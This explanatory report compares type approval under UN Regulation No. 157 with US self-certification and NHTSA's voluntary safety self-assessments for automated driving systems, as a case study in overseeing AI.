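# Type approval versus manufacturer self-certification: what automated driving shows about overseeing AI systems

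## What are type approval and self-certification?

Type approval and self-certification are the two main legal methods governments use to control the safety of new motor vehicles. Under type approval, a public authority decides before sale whether a representative product meets the rules, and its approval covers every copy of that type. Under self-certification, the manufacturer issues its own legal declaration that the product meets the rules, and no official has to approve it first. Japan and the member states of the European Union use type approval, while the United States uses self-certification.

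Both methods were developed for vehicles driven by people. They now also apply to vehicles in which software does some or all of the driving, so automated driving is one of the few fields in which AI systems have been regulated under two mature and quite different methods. Lawmakers who want to oversee general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products, face much the same choice between requiring official permission in advance and relying on the developer's own assurance, with enforcement afterwards.

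### A brake under type approval

Suppose a carmaker has designed the brakes of a new model and wants to sell the car across Europe. It follows the procedure in the 1958 Agreement, a treaty whose parties adopt common technical rules, called UN Regulations, and recognise one another's approvals. Under the treaty's third revision (United Nations, 2016), the carmaker applies to one country's approval authority and may not apply in another country for the same type. Approval authorities, such as Germany's KBA and the Dutch RDW, are the national bodies that grant, extend, refuse or withdraw approvals. The carmaker submits a detailed description with drawings, and as many vehicles or parts as the tests need.

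A technical service then carries out the tests, or watches the manufacturer carry them out. Technical services are testing organisations that the authority designates after an assessment of their skills, and they must be free of influence from interested parties. As an exception, some UN Regulations let an accredited manufacturer act as its own technical service.

The authority picks the variant that will represent the type under the worst conditions, rather than having every version of the car tested, and records its reasons. This is known as "worst-casing". For brakes, the variant might be the heaviest one, because if it stops in time, the lighter ones should too.

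Before granting approval, the authority must also confirm that the factory can keep making brakes like the ones tested. It may accept a certificate to the quality-management standard ISO 9001 as evidence. If all the requirements are met, it issues a numbered approval. In the treaty's example, E4\*58R00/00\*0004\*02, "E4" stands for the Netherlands, "58R" for UN Regulation No. 58, "0004" for the fourth approval that the Dutch authority issued under that regulation, and "02" for the approval's second extension. An extension is a decision that the approval also covers a changed version of the product.

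Every other country that applies the same UN Regulation must now let the product onto its market without asking for further tests or documents. OICA's *The 58 Agreement Questions and answers* (2015), a guide from the international association of vehicle manufacturers, describes this mutual recognition as the cornerstone of the treaty. It spares manufacturers much repeated testing, but it also means a French or Japanese buyer may depend on how carefully a Dutch or German office did its work.

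The authority's job continues after sales begin. The manufacturer certifies that each unit matches the approved type, and the authority reviews the production controls at least once every three years and may pull samples at random. If another country finds that the brakes don't meet the technical requirements, it tells the authority that approved them. That authority must get the fault corrected within three months, or up to six with a single extension, or else suspend or withdraw the approval. Other countries may ban sale and use in the meantime. If the manufacturer changes the design, it must report the change, and the authority then decides whether to amend the papers, extend the approval or require a new one.

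### The same brake in the United States

In the United States the carmaker makes no such application. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 lets the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) write federal motor vehicle safety standards, which are minimum performance requirements for new vehicles and some equipment. Standard No. 135 covers the brakes of light vehicles. Ganesh Shete, a compliance specialist writing in Automotive Testing Technology International in August 2026, gives its main figures: a car travelling at 100 km/h must stop within 70 metres with cold brakes, and within 89 metres in at least one of two consecutive stops with hot brakes.

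The carmaker determines for itself that the car meets this and every other applicable standard, then certifies it by fixing a permanent label beside the driver's seat. NHTSA neither issues type approvals nor certifies vehicles itself (*Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment*, 2026). The manufacturer must by statute use "reasonable care" in certifying, but NHTSA (2020), in a notice on the role of its test procedures, confirmed that it need not run the official test and may rely on simulation or engineering analysis instead. What counts as reasonable also depends on the company's resources, so a small firm may not have to do as much as a large one.

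NHTSA tests cars after their makers have certified them. Since 1968, it has bought new cars and tested them using its published procedures. A manufacturer that determines that its product breaks a standard or has a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days. It must then recall the product by notifying owners and fixing the problem, usually free of charge. NHTSA can also determine this itself and order a recall.

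A part that no federal standard covers needs no certificate, but the manufacturer must still recall it if it proves to have a safety defect. For automated driving, this recall duty is the most important rule in the American system.

The two methods are more alike than they sound. In both, a public body writes the technical rule and the manufacturer vouches for each unit it builds. The 1958 Agreement mentions self-certification, with random sampling on the market, as another way for a country to apply UN Regulations. The methods differ in timing and responsibility. Under type approval, somebody outside the design team has normally looked at the evidence before the first sale, whereas an American model can sell for years without the government testing it. The American manufacturer takes responsibility by declaring compliance itself, and has no official decision to point to when something goes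 wrong.

Mutual recognition works poorly with a country that issues no approvals, and the United States has stayed outside the 1958 Agreement. It belongs instead to the 1998 Agreement, which lets approving and self-certifying countries write global technical regulations together. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, each party then decides through its own domestic process whether and how to adopt a regulation, and it may keep stricter rules. No party has to accept another's approval. A UN working party approved a draft global regulation for automated driving in January 2026, and Sidley's lawyers think the United States will almost certainly not copy it into law.

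### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

Regulators on both sides describe automated driving in terms that come from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its scale runs from 0 to 5, and the levels that matter most here are these:

- At level 2, a driver assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human must supervise it constantly and remains responsible for the driving.
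- At level 3, the system performs the whole driving task under stated conditions. The human may stop supervising but must take over when the system asks.
- At level 4, the system performs the whole driving task under stated conditions and can bring the vehicle to a safe state without human help. A vehicle of this sort may have no steering wheel.

A system at level 3 or above is called an automated driving system (ADS), meaning the hardware and software that together perform the entire driving task. The step from level 2 to level 3 is therefore as much a legal boundary as a technical one, although the two systems can feel similar to the driver.

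The "stated conditions" are called the operational design domain. It covers the roads, speeds, weather, lighting and traffic in which the manufacturer has designed the system to drive, along with any geographical limits. A level number is not very informative without the domain, because a shuttle that circles one business park at walking pace and a taxi that crosses a large city at night may both be level 4.

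### Where an automated driver fits badly

Worst-casing depends on engineers knowing what the worst case is. For brakes they more or less do, because weight, speed, heat and a slippery surface all make stopping harder, and a test track can reproduce them. Nobody can draw up an equivalent list for driving. The system will meet a police officer waving traffic through a red light, a mattress in the fast lane, or some combination that no test engineer thought of. Its response comes largely from software whose behaviour in one scene does not reliably predict its behaviour in the next. Restricting the system to a narrow operational design domain shortens the list but does not make it complete. UN Regulation No. 157 takes this approach in its type-approval rules for automated lane keeping systems, which drive within a motorway lane and can hand control back to the driver. According to the treaty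 record of the United Nations (2020), the regulation has been in force since January 2021 and is applied by 57 parties, which do not include the United States.

Both systems also assume that the product stays the way it was at the moment of approval or certification. But a manufacturer can change an automated driving system overnight in every car that uses it by sending out new software. NHTSA has run into this problem in its exemption programme, through which it can allow vehicles that do not meet every federal standard. It used to fix the conditions for a vehicle's whole life. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) concedes that static terms "cannot account for the dynamic nature of ADS technologies". Since June 2025 the agency has instead planned for "operational authorizations", which it can widen or alter as the system develops. For this limited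 group of vehicles, a self-certifying country has ended up with something close to official permission in advance.

The 1958 Agreement similarly allows exemptions for new technology that conflicts with a UN Regulation. A country may approve the technology provisionally for its own territory while the treaty's committee considers a wider exemption, and the documentation must include tests showing at least equivalent safety. American law also accepts, as one ground for an exemption, that a vehicle is at least as safe overall as ordinary vehicles. In both cases, the applicant has to show equivalence with rules written for cars with a human in them.

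Under self-certification, spot tests after sale are also harder to run on vehicles without manual controls, because many of NHTSA's procedures require a steering wheel or pedals. The stability-control test, for example, uses a machine that turns the steering wheel in a precise pattern. In 2016 the agency told Google that a manufacturer could not validly certify a vehicle that NHTSA had no means of testing. In the 2020 notice it reversed that position and said that a manufacturer acting in good faith and with reasonable care may certify such a vehicle even if the agency cannot run the exact test. This is a plausible reading of the statute, and it removed an obstacle to new designs. But spot tests are a large part of what self-certification offers in place of prior approval, and NHTSA accepted that it might not be able to run them in the usual form on these vehicles.

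The agency has since begun to rewrite the procedures, but the brake standard is awkward to adapt. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for a brake pedal in vehicles that have no manual controls, while keeping the stopping distances. With no pedal to press, the test needs an electronic command, and Shete points out that the industry has not agreed which digital signal corresponds to a human's panic stop. NHTSA's proposal leaves that to each manufacturer's specification. It is also unsettled whether the software that compensates for overheating brakes should be running during the test. The brake test therefore now depends on software and on what the manufacturer chooses to disclose about it.

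### Who certifies the driver?

The brake proposal also shows the limit of what federal standards cover. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, the change ensures that automated vehicles "can physically stop when commanded". No federal standard tests whether the software gives that command in time, so an American manufacturer's certification of the vehicle doesn't cover how the software drives it.

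That was still the position in late 2026, though it may change. On 29 June, Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) noted that the agency had yet to propose substantive performance standards for automated driving systems. At the end of July, NHTSA reported only that it had started work on them. The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda lists the project at the "prerule" stage, with an advance notice, which asks the public for comments, due in October 2026. Carter's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (2026) reported that NHTSA did propose rules in October, but these concern the equipment of vehicles that only an automated system can drive.

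The delay is partly due to legal requirements. The 1966 Act requires every standard to be "stated in objective terms", and a federal appeals court held in 1972 that compliance must rest on instrument readings rather than human opinions. Stopping distance is easy to measure this way, but good driving mostly isn't, because the right speed or gap depends on the situation. NHTSA now hopes to identify separate driving competencies and find an objective, repeatable test for each. Even if it succeeds, passing those tests would not be enough to show that a system drives well on an ordinary street.

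Until such a standard exists, federal control over the driving itself comes mainly after deployment. NHTSA treats unsafe behaviour by an automated driving system as a possible safety defect, which it can investigate and which can lead to a recall. Before deployment, the federal government has largely limited itself to guidance, including an invitation to publish a voluntary safety self-assessment.

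The rest falls to the states, because the federal government has long regulated how manufacturers build vehicles, while the states license drivers, register vehicles and write the traffic laws. The boundary is clear enough with a human driver. NHTSA regulates the brakes, and a state examiner decides whether the person using them can drive. An automated driving system is both vehicle equipment and driver, so it falls within both federal and state responsibilities. The 1966 Act bars states from setting a different standard for any aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard already covers. But no federal standard covers driving competence, so the states have had room to make their own rules on who may test or operate these vehicles. The federal agenda entry calls the result a "patchwork". In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that aims to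 replace it with a clearer federal framework.

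## What must a manufacturer show to have an automated lane keeping system approved?

Approval under UN Regulation No. 157 covers how the software drives, which American certification does not. To get approval, a manufacturer must persuade an authority that its automated lane keeping system (ALKS) drives at least as safely as a competent and careful person. It must submit a file of documents, undergo an audit of its safety processes, and have the system tested on a track and on public roads.

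### From traffic jams to 130 km/h

The first version of the regulation covered passenger cars at up to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. In effect, this limited it to traffic jams. When the treaty's parties voted on it in June 2020, 42 were in favour, none was against and one abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2020), a website that tracks vehicle rules.

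The extension to heavy vehicles came next, and the UN Economic Commission for Europe presented it as the first binding international regulation of its kind, according to Macau Business' *UN adopts 1st intl regulation for level 3 automation in heavy vehicles*.

The parties adopted the largest change, the "01 series" of amendments, in June 2022, and it took effect on 4 January 2023. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), the amendments raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h, allowed lane changes and added duties towards emergency vehicles. Some countries had objected in a working party. GlobalAutoRegs records that the Swiss expert called the higher speed counterproductive because Switzerland was reviewing its traffic rules on the basis of 60 km/h. The experts from Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the proposals either.

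The consolidated text of *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets stricter requirements for systems that operate at higher speeds. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place when the driver fails to take over. The minimum forward range of its sensors also rises, from 46 metres at 60 km/h to 150 metres at 130 km/h. Braking from 130 km/h at the 5 m/s² that the regulation assumes takes about 130 metres, which leaves a margin of only about 20 metres.

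At first only cars and vans could make ordinary lane changes, for example to overtake. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the parties voted 37 to 0 for a supplement with new conditions. The supplement limits such changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of vehicles approaching from behind. The heaviest lorries and buses may move only into lanes with a speed limit for every category of vehicle, which presumably rules out the unrestricted stretches of German autobahn.

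Countries may still approve systems under the original version of the regulation, but since September 2023 other countries have not had to accept new approvals under it. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal to exempt from the regulation any lane keeping system already approved under the new, broader UN regulation on automated driving.

### The competent and careful driver

The core duty is that an active system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It must avoid a collision whenever it can do so safely and without causing another one. It must also obey the traffic rules of the country it is in and handle every situation, including its own failures, without unreasonable risk to anyone.

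An annex defines risk as "unreasonable" if it is higher overall than in a vehicle with a competent and careful human driver. This standard is more demanding than matching the average driver, who is sometimes tired, drunk or looking at a phone. It is also harder to measure, because accident statistics don't separate out careful drivers. The regulation therefore sets firm rules for a few situations and provides two mathematical models of a good driver for the rest.

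The system must stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any speed at which it operates. It must also avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and left too small a gap. When travelling at up to 60 km/h, it must avoid a pedestrian who steps into its path in plain view at a walking speed of up to 5 km/h. In the earlier version, reproduced in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2022), the pedestrian requirement covered the system's whole speed range. Above 60 km/h, the newer text requires only "strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". The higher speed limit therefore came with a real concession, since people do get out of broken-down cars on motorways.

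Where no firm rule applies, the system must do at least as well as a competent and careful driver could. Both driver models help determine which collisions such a driver could have prevented.

Performance model 1 describes a driver who can only brake. Suppose a slower car in the next lane begins to move into the driver's lane. Cars normally wander up to 0.375 metres from the centre of their lane, so the modelled driver suspects nothing until the other car passes that point. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, and the car starts to slow 0.75 seconds later. Braking builds over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², as in a hard emergency stop.

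If a car is doing 60 km/h and the other car 40 km/h, the gap between them shrinks by about 6.4 metres in the 1.15 seconds before the faster car begins to slow, and by another 3.6 metres while it brakes to the other car's speed. The driver in the model therefore needs a gap of roughly 10 metres when the other car leaves its normal range of wandering. If the gap is smaller, the collision counts as unpreventable by human standards, though the drafters expected automated systems to prevent some of these collisions too.

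Performance model 2, which the earlier version did not have, describes a driver who anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to it. The driver first checks whether the other car, at its present lateral speed, will reach the driver's lane before the driver has completely passed it. If it will, the driver judges the gap ahead on two assumptions: a cautious one, that the other car might suddenly brake at 7 m/s², and an urgent one, that it will hold its speed.

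Each assumption yields a score from 0 to 1. The score is 0 if the gap is long enough for comfortable braking at 4 m/s² and 1 if it is too short even for the hardest braking the model allows, 6 m/s², and it rises linearly in between. While the urgent score is 0, the driver brakes at the cautious score times 4 m/s². Once the urgent score is above 0, braking increases from 4 towards 6 m/s² in proportion to that score. The driver starts braking 0.75 seconds after identifying the need to.

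With the same two cars at steady speeds of 60 and 40 km/h, this driver would begin to slow gently when the gap fell below about 42 metres, and would reach the full comfortable rate of deceleration at about 29 metres. Harder braking would begin at 8 metres and reach its maximum at 6.7 metres. Model 2 therefore prevents many collisions by reacting early, whereas model 1 relies on braking harder later. The two models may disagree about which collisions are preventable, and the regulation allows either as guidance. The software for model 2 is public, so outsiders can at least rerun its classifications.

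### When another car cuts in

For cut-ins there is also a binding formula. It uses the time to collision, meaning the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. The system must avoid the collision if

time to collision > relative speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

at the moment when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The first term comes from the ordinary braking formula. To shed a relative speed *v* at 6 m/s², a car needs a distance of *v*² / (2 × 6), and dividing that by *v* turns it into a time. The 0.35 seconds allow for the delay before the brakes take full effect.

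If an ALKS car is travelling at 60 km/h and another car enters its lane at 40 km/h, the relative speed is 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s. The first term is then 0.46 seconds and the limit is about 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. If the other car enters further ahead than that, the ALKS car must not hit it. If the ALKS car is travelling at 130 km/h and a lorry pulls out ahead of it at 80 km/h, the limit is about 1.5 seconds, or 21 metres.

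Two further conditions are that the other car holds its speed and that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the measurement. In the 60 and 40 km/h example, the gap shrinks by 4 metres in those 0.72 seconds, so it was about 8.5 metres when the movement became visible. If the other car also left its normal range of wandering at that moment, the formula is slightly stricter than model 1, whose driver needs 10 metres.

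If another driver cuts in closer than the limit, the formula no longer applies and the system is again judged against the general benchmark. The manufacturer must still show that the system will not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy in such cases. Without that condition, a system could hand over to its driver a moment before impact and officially not have been driving when the crash happened.

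### The documents and the hazard analysis

No authority can test every situation that the core duty covers, so the manufacturer must make much of its case for approval in documents. A short description of the system becomes part of the approval. The manufacturer also gives the authority a fuller package, and the authority must ensure that it remains available for at least ten years after production of the type ends. The most important evidence, the hazard analysis and the validation results, can be missing from the authority's file because the manufacturer may keep it confidential. The manufacturer must open this material to inspection, for example at its engineering offices, and keep it for the same ten years.

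The package must list every variable that the system senses and explain how each one affects the system's behaviour. It must also give the limits of the operational design domain and the types of situation in which the system will ask the driver to take over. The manufacturer outlines the software architecture and names the design methods and tools it used. The one sentence on machine learning requires the manufacturer to document how any continuously learning algorithms in the system process data. The text does not specifically require information about the training data of a network that has stopped learning, although such networks are a common way to recognise vehicles and lane markings.

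The hazard analysis begins with the harm the vehicle as a whole could do. Engineers then start from a hazard, such as needless hard braking, and look for design faults that could produce it. They also suppose that a component fails and trace the consequences. The regulation suggests established methods for this, such as fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis. It also suggests system-theoretic process analysis, which looks for unsafe interactions between parts that are all working as intended.

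An ALKS can cause a crash even when no part is broken, if low sun hides a vehicle from a camera or the software misjudges what another driver will do. The regulation covers such hazards under "operational safety" and malfunctions under "functional safety", and requires the manufacturer to deal with both. The analysis must also cover foreseeable misuse by the driver, tampering and cyberattacks.

Finally, the manufacturer must support its conclusions with validation results showing that the system will not increase risk compared with manual driving, either overall or in any single safety-relevant scenario. The scenario requirement is stricter, because a manufacturer can't offset poor handling of cut-ins by pointing out that its system never speeds. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for either requirement. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, and the authority judges whether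 they are appropriate.

### The process audit

The authority also examines the company. The manufacturer must show that it has a safety management system, meaning processes for finding, reducing and tracking risk from design until the product is retired, and that its staff follow them. These processes must cover requirements, testing, failure tracking and software release. The departments responsible for functional safety, operational safety and cybersecurity must have effective ways to communicate with one another. Suppliers need comparable arrangements, and the company must monitor crashes and other safety-relevant incidents once the vehicles are on the road.

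Auditing processes is useful because most of the evidence in the file comes from the manufacturer's own engineers. An authority that can't repeat their work can at least check whether they worked in a disciplined way. The assessors must be competent in two standards, ISO 26262 on functional safety and ISO/PAS 21448 on hazards that arise without a malfunction. Still, a well-run process can produce a system that drives badly, and the periodic "independent" audits that the regulation requires are internal to the manufacturer.

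The parties are also reconsidering how to keep the audit current. In September 2026 a UN working party backed a proposal from Britain and Germany to bring the rules on the safety management system's continued compliance into line with those for driver assistance systems. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the change would apply when an authority grants an extension of approval.

### Spot checks and deliberate faults

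The authority spot-checks hazards of its own choosing and does not have to work through the whole hazard analysis. For each hazard, it checks that the safety argument is understandable and logical, and that the manufacturer has built the protective measure into the system. It also checks that the validation plans cover a reasonable range of scenarios and that the manufacturer has completed them. The regulation sets no minimum number of hazards to check, so the depth of the review depends heavily on the authority's staff and how much time they have.

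To test the analysis's claims about what happens when a part breaks, the authority simulates an internal failure by feeding the corresponding signals into an electrical unit or mechanical element. It then checks whether the system warns the driver and whether the car remains controllable. The authority must do this for at least one unit, but it is not allowed to test several failures at once. For a combination of faults, such as a blinded camera and a failing steering motor, it has only the manufacturer's analysis.

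The authority can accept simulation as further support for the safety argument, particularly for scenarios that are hard to reproduce on a track or in traffic. The manufacturer must then show what the simulator covers and how well its results match physical tests. Simulation cannot replace the track and road tests that the regulation prescribes.

### The track tests

On a closed track, the authority or a technical service acting on its behalf conducts or witnesses a minimum set of tests. The United Nations text includes the following:

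- The car keeps its lane on straight and curved sections while a vehicle ahead swerves and another drives close beside it. For systems limited to 60 km/h, this lasts at least five minutes.
- It approaches a stationary car, motorcycle and pedestrian dummy, a partly blocked lane, and several obstacles in a row.
- It follows a vehicle that brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more.
- Other vehicles cut in at various distances and speeds, or swerve away to reveal something stationary in the lane.
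- It drives towards a harmless object, such as a manhole lid, and must not make an emergency stop.

The authority also checks the sensor ranges the manufacturer declared. Systems that can change lanes undergo further tests with vehicles approaching from behind or moving into the same space.

The manufacturer knows this list but not the exact values. The authority chooses the speeds, the distances, the type and position of the target and the curvature of the lane. It may also add other combinations and tests within the system's operational design domain. The pass criteria come from the general requirements, which apply to every combination of conditions the system is supposed to handle. A manufacturer that tuned its software to a few published test cases would therefore run a considerable risk of failing.

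The tests must include difficult cases and, where they exist, unavoidable ones. Under model 1, a case is difficult if braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent the collision, and unavoidable if even braking at 7.6 m/s² would not. For unavoidable cases, the manufacturer must show that the system still acts to reduce the harm, and may use documents to do so if the authority agrees.

The authority may also assess how the system handles more unusual situations, such as faded lane markings, emergency vehicles, a driver coming the wrong way or a person directing traffic, if it thinks this is justified. It can do so through a physical test, a simulation or suitable documents. A system may therefore be approved without a physical test of how it responds to a police officer waving vehicles past an accident.

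### The road test

Once the car has passed the track tests and the authority has completed a risk assessment, the car is tested in ordinary traffic on public roads. The earlier version of the regulation required this test but set no minimum length. The 2023 revision specifies a list of scenarios and a duration.

The authority selects the routes, times of day and environmental conditions. The mandatory scenarios include attempts to switch the system on in a city and on an unsuitable stretch of motorway, where it must not activate. They also include the driver overriding the system with the steering wheel, accelerator and brake. The system must respond to road signs, changing speed limits, vehicles merging ahead and at least ten encounters with stop-and-go traffic. Tunnels, roadworks, closed lanes and approaching emergency vehicles are only "recommended". If one of these does not occur, the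 manufacturer may supply results from its own validation tests instead.

The test must last until the car has encountered all the mandatory scenarios and driven at least 5 hours in heavy congestion and, if the system is designed for it, 10 hours in free-flowing traffic. Heavy congestion means an average speed of 15 to 55 km/h with frequent braking and accelerating. The authority may instead stop the test after 16 hours in total, even if the car has not driven the required hours in each type of traffic. Sixteen hours is enough to reveal clumsy driving but provides very little evidence about rare crashes.

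Instruments record the car's speed, acceleration, lane position and distance to nearby vehicles, and nobody may alter or remove the data. The authority checks following distances and lane position against the numerical requirements. It must also make at least a qualitative judgement of whether the car obeys traffic rules, adapts to the weather, avoids needless braking that endangers others, and cooperates reasonably in dense merging traffic. This qualitative test lets an examiner fail a car for bad driving that no formula captures, but American law requires objective measurement and would have trouble accommodating it.

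### Handing back control

An ALKS is a level 3 system, so the manufacturer must also show that the system can safely hand control back to a human. The system may start only when the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over. To count as available, the driver must have met at least two separate criteria within the last 30 seconds. These may concern blinking, eye closure, deliberate movements of the head or body, or use of the controls. The manufacturer chooses the criteria and must justify them with documented evidence.

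If the driver no longer meets these conditions, the system warns them immediately. Within 15 seconds, it must issue a "transition demand", a request that the driver take over. It must also do so if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, or if a fault prevents the system from meeting the regulation's requirements. Before a known event such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop if nobody responds. For an unexpected event, such as a load falling from a truck, it must come as soon as the system detects it.

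The demand combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration and becomes more insistent within four seconds. Any film or game on the car's built-in display stops. The system keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, it waits at least ten seconds before starting a "minimum risk manoeuvre", unless there is a severe failure. The car turns on its hazard lights, slows at a target rate of no more than 4 m/s² and stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane.

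A driver who falls asleep just after satisfying the criteria could go unnoticed for 30 seconds, then ignore the warning for another 15 and the demand for 10 more. In those 55 seconds, a car at 130 km/h would travel about two kilometres. The regulation can allow this only because the system has to keep driving safely throughout, without relying on the human as a quick backup.

When the driver takes back control, the car must not switch automatically to a driver assistance function that continues to steer or control the speed, because the driver could easily believe that the automated system was still driving. Emergency braking and other protective functions stay on.

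### The event recorder

Every vehicle with an ALKS must have a data storage system, and the driver cannot activate the ALKS unless that system is working. It records when and how the ALKS was switched on or off, and when and why the ALKS issued a takeover request. It also records emergency manoeuvres, minimum risk manoeuvres, severe failures and collisions. Each entry includes the date, the time and a reference to the software then in the car.

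The data must survive a crash of the severity used in standard impact tests and remain readable if the vehicle loses main power. The manufacturer must protect the data against manipulation and explain how to read them. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. The working party has considered requiring space for 2,500 entries, which it thought would correspond to about six months of use. National law determines who may see the data.

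This recorder is mainly meant to establish who was driving. It does not have to store camera images or how the software interpreted what was in front of the car, so investigators may learn little from it about why the system made a mistake. Its clock may be off by up to a second in either direction, which is longer than the 0.81-second limit in the cut-in example. The entries must still show the order of events, and investigators can combine them with data from the vehicle's separate crash recorder if it has one.

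### What rests on the manufacturer's word

Part of the approval process closely resembles American self-certification. The manufacturer must sign a statement that the system is free from unreasonable risks for the driver, the occupants and other road users. The authority examines the argument behind that statement, and the vehicle can't go on sale under the regulation unless the authority is satisfied. But under the United Nations text, the manufacturer remains responsible for safety over the system's lifetime. Approval means that an authority found the remaining risk acceptable at the time, based largely on evidence from the manufacturer.

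The authority can check some claims more thoroughly than others. It can measure a declared sensor range on the track, but it has to rely much more heavily on the manufacturer's documents to judge how ageing affects those sensors, how the system behaves under every possible load, or whether the hazard analysis covers all the relevant scenarios.

The approval authority is in its weakest position when judging whether a system follows foreign traffic rules. Mutual recognition lets the system into every country that applies the regulation, and it must obey local rules in each, but the authority need not test the car in all of them. The approval form has an appendix that lists the treaty's parties, from Germany to Pakistan, with a column for whether the manufacturer has declared that the system "had been assessed to comply with local traffic rules". The form also has room for restrictions, but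 it does not require a record of who made the assessment or how. A Dutch approval could therefore rest on test drives in the Netherlands and, for Italian road signs, on the manufacturer's declaration.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany proposed in January 2026 to reinstate a duty on the approving authority to inform its counterparts in every country where the manufacturer intends to deploy the system, before granting the approval. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a formal proposal in April would have required manufacturers to give authorities brief details of the system before applying, and would then have given the other countries 30 days to comment on the planned approval. It also reports that the manufacturers' association OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA did not support mandatory pre-announcement.

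In July the two associations submitted their own text, and in September the working party adopted it with British amendments. Under the July text, a manufacturer whose system can operate in several territories would have to explain how it identified the traffic rules in each and what testing it did for each. The approving authority would have to inform and consult the other authorities at least 30 days before granting approval. They could comment on how it interprets the regulation, and if they disagreed, the treaty's dispute settlement procedure would apply. The treaty's parties are due to vote on the amended proposal in March 2027.

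## What did the US federal government ask developers to show?

The US federal government does not require a developer to show how well an automated driving system drives before the system goes on the road, unless the vehicle needs an exemption from a federal standard. Since 2017 it has invited developers to publish a voluntary safety self-assessment, and since 2021 it has required them to report crashes. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a more demanding voluntary programme with outside assessors, but withdrew it in June 2026.

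### Twelve topics and no verdict

The invitation appears in NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, guidance published in 2017 to replace a 2016 policy. It lists 12 "safety elements" for developers to consider. Five concern the driving itself: the engineering process behind the system, the operational design domain, how the system detects and responds to objects and events, how it falls back when something goes wrong, and how developers validate it. The other seven are the human interface, cybersecurity, occupant protection in a crash, the system's behaviour after a crash, data recording, consumer education and training, and compliance with federal, state and local law.

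For many of these elements, the guidance encourages a documented process for assessment, testing and validation, but it sets no pass mark. For example, a developer should have a process for bringing a faulty vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", preferably by stopping it outside the active traffic lanes, but the guidance gives no figure for how quickly or reliably the vehicle should do this. NHTSA said this was because the technology was changing fast and no single standard existed for measuring a company's methods.

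The self-assessment is a public summary of this work, intended particularly for state officials and consumers. It should be concise and leave out confidential business information. For each element, NHTSA encourages the company to acknowledge either that it considered the element during development or that the element doesn't apply.

Publishing an assessment is voluntary, and a company that chooses to publish one does not have to do so before testing or deployment. No federal official approves the document. NHTSA also strongly encouraged states not to make the guidance a legal requirement. States that require a permit nevertheless review the assessments before issuing one, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the paperwork for renewing the scheme.

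### What a reader can check

Suppose a robotaxi company writes that its cars detect their own faults and pull over safely. A reader learns that the company has considered faults and is willing to make a public claim about them. But the company can leave out which faults its engineers tried, how often the car stopped in a live lane instead, and what failure rate it considers acceptable. Under UN Regulation No. 157, by contrast, the approval authority simulates at least one such fault itself and sees what the car does.

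Other statements are easier for outsiders to check. If a company describes its operational design domain as dry daytime streets in one suburb, anyone who sees its cars driving themselves downtown in the rain knows that they are operating outside that domain. But checking a claim that the system is safer than a human driver requires data on crashes and miles driven, and the guidance does not ask companies to publish either.

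Two researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, raised this problem when NHTSA asked for comments on renewing the scheme in October 2024. They wanted each assessment to explain how and where the company would publish its crash and exposure data, so that outsiders could "validate or contradict safety claims". NHTSA replied that it would first have to revise the 2017 guidance, and that no revision was under way.

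Comparing two companies is also difficult because each chooses its own format, layout and wording, and NHTSA offered an illustrative template for only one of the 12 elements. One company may therefore describe its validation tests at length while another states only that it ran some, and both will have done what the guidance suggests.

### Who published one

For the renewal, NHTSA also estimated how many developers had taken part. Its staff combined the agency's index of self-assessments with California's list of permit holders and the companies that had filed crash reports, then removed those no longer operating in the United States. Of the 59 developers left, 27 had published something since 2017.

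The count of 27 is generous because it includes two companies that had only a web page with no structured assessment and four that NHTSA listed under "inactive pointer location", which suggests dead links. Nine of the remaining 21 assessments dated from 2021 or earlier. NHTSA knew of no company that had updated its full document, although two had added an appendix. The older assessments may therefore describe software that the companies have since replaced.

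NHTSA estimates that a company spends about 600 hours preparing an assessment, at a labour cost of roughly $70,600. It expects its staff to read each one in less than an hour, and puts the total cost to the government at $256.24 a year. These figures fit a scheme in which officials read the assessments for general awareness without evaluating them.

It is hard to tell why the 32 other developers published nothing. NHTSA suggests that a company's maturity, the state of its system and its partnerships all affect whether it will publish. A company with a poor safety process can also choose not to publish, and a reader of the index can't distinguish it from a start-up that has barely begun testing.

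### Reporting crashes

NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires named companies to report certain crashes within a set time of learning about them. The order covers automated driving systems and level 2 driver assistance systems. Before 2021, NHTSA learned of crashes involving automation through the press, the police or companies that chose to mention them.

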